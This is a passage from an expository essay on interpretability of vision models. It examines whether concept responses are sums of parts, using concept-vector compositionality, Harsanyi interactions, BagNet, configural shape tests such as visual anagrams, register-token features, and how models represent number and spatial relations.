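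### Adding concept vectors

One version of the claim concerns directions in a model's activations. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, call concept vectors compositional if the vector for a combination is a weighted sum of the vectors for its members:

$$R(c_i \cup c_j) = w_i\, R(c_i) + w_j\, R(c_j)$$

Here $R(c)$ is the vector for concept $c$, and both weights are positive. So the vector for "red sphere" should be a weighted sum of the vectors for "red" and "sphere".

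They tested this on CLIP with pictures of single objects in three shapes and three colours, and with photographs of birds in three colours and three sizes. They averaged CLIP's vectors for all images that show a concept, and used the result as a stand-in for the concept's true vector. They then scored each image by its cosine similarity to the vectors for "red" and "sphere", and trained a linear model to predict from those scores whether the image showed a red sphere. The table gives the average precision, where 1 is perfect, for these averaged vectors and for vectors that other methods found without labels.

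| Origin of the vectors | Coloured shapes | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over labelled images | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| PCA (directions of greatest variation) | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| ACE (clusters of similar activations) | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Semi-NMF (a matrix factorisation) | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Stein and colleagues' method | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Random baseline | 0.57 | 0.45 |

CLIP's own vectors seem to add up fairly well, but common extraction methods often find vectors that don't. A vector can pick out its own concept and still combine badly with others. For example, the vectors found by matrix factorisation separated images with a given colour or shape from the rest quite well (an average AUC of 0.907), but they combined worse than those from PCA.

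In the averages, colours were roughly perpendicular to shapes, but red and blue were not perpendicular to each other. Stein and colleagues' method enforces this pattern by finding one group of related concepts at a time and removing that group's directions before searching for the next. It was perfect on the coloured shapes but no better than PCA on the birds.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) hypothesises a similar structure for DINOv2, in which a token is a sum of several mixtures. For example, one mixture might place the token as a rabbit among animals, another as brown among colours, and a third as fluffy among textures.

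These tests don't establish that a concept's response is the sum of its parts, partly because they used only attributes of a single object. The attributes of a red sphere beside a blue cube have the same sum as those of a blue sphere beside a red cube. A vision transformer can distinguish the two scenes because each patch has its own vector, but a single vector for the whole image would need to contain more than the sum to distinguish them.

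Average precision also measures only ranking. If "red" and "sphere" contribute 1 each, a red sphere gets 2 and everything else gets 1 or 0, so the sum ranks red spheres first. But a feature that is active *only* for red spheres needs a threshold between 1 and 2, and its activation is then no longer a sum of two contributions, even if the vectors it is computed from add perfectly.

### Measuring an interaction

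To measure how far a response departs from a sum, let $v$ be the concept's activation when only certain motifs are visible. The interaction between motifs $A$ and $B$ is

$$I(A,B) = v(A \text{ and } B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{neither})$$

This is the amount by which $A$'s contribution changes when $B$ is also present. The invented car detector gave 0 for wheels alone, 0 for windows alone and 0.6 for both, so the interaction is 0.6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.6, and the whole response is due to the combination. The table compares this with other ways of combining the same two inputs, 1.0 from wheels and 0.8 from windows.

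| Rule | Wheels | Windows | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1.2, then ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Subtract 0.5, then ReLU | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Plain sum | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Larger of the two | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

Only the plain sum fits the strong claim. The second rule has an interaction even though either part alone can activate the detector, because the threshold of 0.5 is subtracted from each part when it appears alone, but only once when both appear. A negative interaction, as in the last row, means the parts are partly redundant.

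With more than two parts, the same idea gives a quantity from game theory called the Harsanyi dividend, or Harsanyi interaction. For a set $S$ of parts it is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\big(v(T) - v(\varnothing)\big)$$

where $T$ runs over every subset of $S$, $|T|$ is the number of parts in $T$, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the activation with everything hidden. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) gives an equivalent rule that is easier to picture. To get the interaction of a group plus one more part, take the group's interaction with that part present and subtract its interaction with the part absent.

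The earlier dog-head detector needs at least three of eyes, snout, fur and tongue. One or two parts give 0, so all the single and pairwise terms are 0. Any three parts give 0.5, so each of the four three-part terms is 0.5. These add up to 2.0, but the detector's output for all four parts is only 1.5, so the four-part term must be −0.5. The detector therefore has five non-zero interactions, even though it uses only one addition and one threshold. The interactions describe its behaviour accurately but are a roundabout description of its mechanism, which has no separate step for "eyes, snout and fur".

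The number of possible terms doubles with each added part, because a part is either in a subset or out of it, so $n$ parts have $2^n$ subsets. Ten parts have 1,024 subsets, and the 196 patches of an ordinary vision transformer have about $10^{59}$, far too many to compute.

### Whether a few interactions are enough

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) restates a theorem that bears on the strong claim: the activation for any set of visible parts equals $v(\varnothing)$ plus the interactions of all its subsets. This is true of every network because the interactions are defined to make it true. The response is therefore always a sum if combinations may count as terms, and the open question is how many terms it needs.

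Ren and colleagues argue that few interactions between parts are needed to explain a network's score. They calculated interactions in networks including AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, on small image tasks such as recognising a handwritten digit or spotting glasses on a face, and in networks for three-dimensional shapes. In each case, a few interactions were strong and most were close to zero. For motorbikes, the light and front wheel together usually raised the score, while the front wheel with the back and middle of the frame usually lowered it. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) puts the number of strong interactions at about 20 to 80. For an image with ten parts, that would be between 2% and 8% of the possible interactions.

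They also prove that the interactions must be sparse under three conditions:

- Interactions among more than some number $M$ of parts are zero.
- On average, the network's output rises as more of the image becomes visible.
- The network's confidence doesn't fall too sharply when part of the image is hidden.

The first condition assumes much of what is in dispute. Ren and colleagues defend it on the grounds that an interaction among 100 parts would vanish if any one part were hidden, making it an overfitted pattern of little use. The argument is reasonable, but they measured high-order interactions in language models rather than vision models. They also admit that such interactions appear in some special cases, though they say these can be summarised as one simple effect.

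A later paper, *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), modified the way interactions are extracted. The resulting interactions were sparser than those from the original formula and generalised better, so the number of interactions needed to describe a network depends partly on how the researcher defines them. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* points out that no theory guarantees that a strong interaction is a meaningful concept, and *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) similarly concedes that an interaction need not match a concept people would recognise.

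Much of this evidence comes from one group, which by its own count has published more than fifteen papers on the subject. The evidence also depends on what replaces the hidden parts, for the same reason that the blank canvas was a problem for insertion tests. For example, I(S) for wheels and windows could change if the missing windows were replaced with grey squares instead of more bodywork.

Sparsity is plausible for an image cut into about ten parts. But hiding one part leaves the others in place, so none of these measurements shows what would happen if the parts were rearranged, for example if a car's wheels were on its roof.

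### A network that can't see arrangement

The best case for the strong claim is a network that satisfies it by design. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a variant of ResNet-50 called BagNet, in which each final feature depends on one small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier scores each square for each class, and the network averages the scores without using the squares' positions. In their example, five unconnected wheels would be stronger evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

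Such a network classifies images better than one might expect. With squares 33 pixels wide, its top five predictions included the right class for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With squares 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. The most influential squares were sometimes odd. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in ImageNet photographs hold the fish up.

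A linear bag of features also has no interactions between distant parts. If $\ell(x)$ is the score for a class and each $\delta_i$ masks one square, then

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

as long as the masked squares are far enough apart. In words, masking them all together lowers the score by exactly the total of masking each one alone. Brendel and Bethge calculated both sides of this equation for ordinary networks and correlated them across images. For VGG-16 the two sides agreed closely once the masked squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction.

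The correlation may understate the interactions, though. If masking everything together always did half the total damage of masking each part separately, the correlation would be perfect even though the equation was badly wrong.

VGG-16 also kept most of its accuracy when an algorithm scrambled images into textures that preserved their local patterns but destroyed their overall shape. Its accuracy fell from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. For a network like this, a list of local motifs comes close to explaining the answer. Arrangement may still sometimes affect VGG-16's answers, and even a BagNet can be sensitive to how smaller parts fit together within a 33-pixel square.

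### Tests of arrangement

Many tests of arrangement come from research on how people see faces. In the composite-face task, which Andrew Young and colleagues introduced in 1987, participants name a celebrity from the top half of a face while the bottom half belongs to someone else. *Testing Differential Holistic Processing Within a Face* explains that this is harder when the halves line up than when one is shifted sideways, so people can't easily ignore the other half of an aligned face. In a related task, participants identify a nose or mouth better within a whole face than alone. *A Review and Clarification of the Terms “holistic,” “configural,” and “relational”* reports a composite effect for faces and human bodies but none for dogs or the fronts of cars. *A featural account for own-face processing?* adds that the standard measures of holistic processing correlate poorly with each other,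 so "holistic" may cover several different processes.

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, applied this idea to objects. They altered animal silhouettes in ways that kept the outline's local features but disrupted how they fit together. For their "Frankenstein" figures, they cut each silhouette across the middle, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the pieces. According to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*, these figures confused people but not the convolutional networks. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, recall an earlier experiment in which scrambling an object's parts had little effect on a network's answers but badly disrupted human recognition, whereas adding small serrations to the outline did the opposite.

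A Frankenstein test works poorly on symmetrical animals, because flipping half of one hardly changes it. Black silhouettes also hide details that might reveal the arrangement. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by using pairs of pictures made from the same sixteen square pieces. The pieces can show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another, for example. An image generator made each pair by starting from noise and refining the pieces toward both pictures at once.

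The dataset has 72 pairs covering nine animals. A model gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both pictures, so random guessing would succeed about 1.2% of the time. A model that responds only to which pieces are present must give the same answer twice and can't succeed at all. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, including these:

| Model | Trained on | Pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images and captions | 77.8% |
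| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images and captions | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images alone | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | 16.7% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | Class labels | 5.5% |

The older conclusion that networks barely use overall shape therefore doesn't extend to the best transformers trained on captions or on images alone, some of which came close to human performance. SigLIP and the label-trained transformer have almost the same ImageNet accuracy (75.0% and 76.4%), so accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed that SigLIP recognised more than three times as many pairs. SigLIP answered by matching pictures to text, while most of the others used an ImageNet classifier, but EVA-CLIP also used a classifier and scored the same as SigLIP. The models also differ in how much data they learned from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

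Some networks are trained on pictures whose textures have been replaced at random, which makes them favour an object's shape when shape and texture conflict. This training had little or no effect on how many anagrams they recognised.

### How transformers use the arrangement

Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one block of DINOv2 at a time to find out where the model processes arrangement. The number of recognised pairs fell sharply when patches could attend only to others within one or two steps, most of all in the middle blocks, but almost nothing changed when they could attend only to patches further away. The label-trained transformer depended less on distant patches.

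However, the two conditions remove very different numbers of patches. A patch has at most 13 patches within two steps, counting itself, while DINOv2's grid has 256. The near-only condition therefore removes about 95% of the patches and the far-only condition about 5%. Removing the same number of patches at random for each condition would help to show whether distance matters or just the amount of information lost.

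Comparing whole-image vectors gives separate evidence. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces had more similar vectors than two wolves made from different pieces. Past the middle of the network this reversed, and by the last layers sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, images made from the same pieces stayed more similar in every layer.

These results rule out an explanation that lists image patches and their contributions, but it is less clear that they rule out one that lists motifs. Moving the pieces creates new shapes across the joins, so a trunk in the elephant picture may not exist anywhere in the wolf picture, and SigLIP could tell the two apart by their parts. BagNet's failure excludes parts up to 33 pixels wide, but each piece is 64 pixels wide and a trunk can extend over several pieces. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that their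 test is about whole objects and doesn't directly examine how parts compose. To test the strong claim about motifs, a researcher would have to keep the trunk, ears and legs intact, move them to the wrong places, and check that the features for those parts stayed equally active while the elephant feature changed.

### Features with no place in the image

Some features have no location in the image. Many recent transformers have register tokens, extra vectors that, like the class token, don't correspond to any patch. The model can store information about the whole image in these instead of in its patch tokens.

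Fel, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 32,000 features on a DINOv2 model with four registers, and recorded where each feature was active across 1.4 million images. Only one feature was active only on the class token. It was active for every image, so it seems to mark the token itself rather than anything in the picture. Hundreds were active only on the registers, and these seemed to represent global properties such as lighting style, motion blur, artistic style or wide-angle lens distortion.

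An activation map of such a feature is blank because the feature doesn't activate on any image patch. Tracing backward from the feature might still identify the pixels that contribute to it, but Fel and colleagues named these features from the images that activate them, so names such as "motion blur" are tentative.

They also found "Elsewhere" features, which are active everywhere except on a particular object. One is active in the background of a photograph of a rabbit but becomes inactive if the rabbit is removed. It roughly represents "this patch isn't the rabbit, but there is one in the picture", which describes a patch's relation to the rest of the image. A heatmap would wrongly suggest that the model recognises rabbits by the grass in the background. Elsewhere features were among the three most important for several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats.

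### Lighting and number

A feature can have parts without having a location in the image. Suppose a feature for bright lighting is simply the average brightness of all 196 patches. It fully satisfies the strong claim, since each patch contributes separately, without interactions. Yet a list of its parts would include every patch, with none standing out. In an evenly lit photograph, an insertion test would give a straight line whatever the order of the patches, so no explanation could do better than a random one. A realistic lighting feature would have to be more complicated, since a black coat in sunlight is darker than a white wall at dusk.

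Number fails in another way. One of the non-local features that Han and colleagues found in CLIP was for "three". Every picture of three apples contains an apple, and so does every picture of two, so apples have a distinctiveness of 0 bits for three compared with two. No other part will do better. A feature for exactly three could nevertheless work from apples alone. If $s$ is the number of apples, added up over the image, then

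$$\text{three} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-3)\big)$$

is 1 when $s = 3$ and 0 for any other whole number. For a picture of three apples, the whole response is an interaction among all three. The parts list would contain a single entry, "apple", and would leave out the only thing that matters.

There is some evidence that models represent number in a form like $s$. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, asked four vision-language models which side of a picture had more dots. The models were right 72% to 87% of the time without writing out any reasoning, where guessing would give 50%. The total area of the dots didn't always match their number, so area alone was an unreliable cue. A linear classifier could also find the answer in the average of all the image tokens. Replacing a picture's image tokens with those of a picture with the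 opposite answer tended to shift the model's scores towards that answer, at least in the early and middle layers. However, a model can compare two quantities in this way without a feature for "three".

The same four models could represent each part of a problem but often failed to combine the parts. They averaged between 87% and 91% on separate questions about colour, number, position and partly hidden shapes. When they had to say which side of a scene had more red circles, and some shapes were partly hidden, they averaged 58.6%, barely better than guessing. Some of this drop could come from small errors adding up over several shapes. Letting the models reason in text first raised the average to 75.5%.

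Older convolutional networks also had trouble with relations. Baker and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to say which of two polygons had more sides. The networks learned to do this for polygons with three to five sides but fell to chance with six to ten. People learned the rule from a few examples and easily applied it to new shapes. In another task, the networks had to decide whether a dot was inside a closed figure. They reached about 74% accuracy after retraining, but follow-up tests indicated that they weren't using enclosure.

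Baker and colleagues argue that shape depends only on the relations between elements. A square can consist of small green dots, for example, but it would still be a square if it had a different color, were made of other elements or appeared somewhere else.

### Counting relations as parts

Someone who favours explanation by parts can reply that relations and positions count as parts too. If a car needs wheels below windows, then "wheels below windows" is itself a part, and a list of parts that includes it leaves nothing out.

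Some networks do encode where parts appear. The weights of the car unit in InceptionV1 depend on position, so its inputs are wheels *at the bottom* and windows *at the top*. The residual replacement model revealed position features in transformers too. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found three features that were active across the whole dataset and marked whether a token was at the left, right or bottom of the image.

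*VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) is a benchmark of 3,011 concepts, from colours and edges to actions and spatial relations, each with a marked region in the images that show it. Since the evidence for a relation often lies in how two things are placed, the region may cover both things and the space between them. The benchmark tests whether a vision-language model's internal evidence for a concept falls in the right region. For objects and parts, the best average precision was 36.9%, compared with 5.0% at random. For actions and relations, it was 34.2%, compared with 17.7% at random, or only about twice chance.

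An image region can't fully identify a relation. "The cat is on the box" and "the box is on the cat" would have much the same region, even though only one is true of a given picture. To explain a response by a relation, we also need to know which object has which role.

So the reply changes what "part" means. A wheel is a visual pattern that we can cut out and paste onto a blank canvas, whereas "below" is a relation that we can test only by moving things. The list of parts also becomes much longer. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and with four possible relations per pair (above, below, left or right), that gives 180 possible entries before we consider groups of three.

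The reply is strongest when the model has a feature for the relation, or weights that tie a motif to a place, because a researcher can find and ablate either. It is weakest when researchers list the relation only because the other parts failed to account for the response. If any relation can count as a part, "all sixteen pieces in exactly this order" could be a component of the elephant, and the list would fit any result. Ren and colleagues' theorem has the same problem, since a sum that may include every combination of parts always matches the model's output. The claim is informative about a particular model only if someone decides beforehand how many terms the sum may have and how many parts each term may combine.
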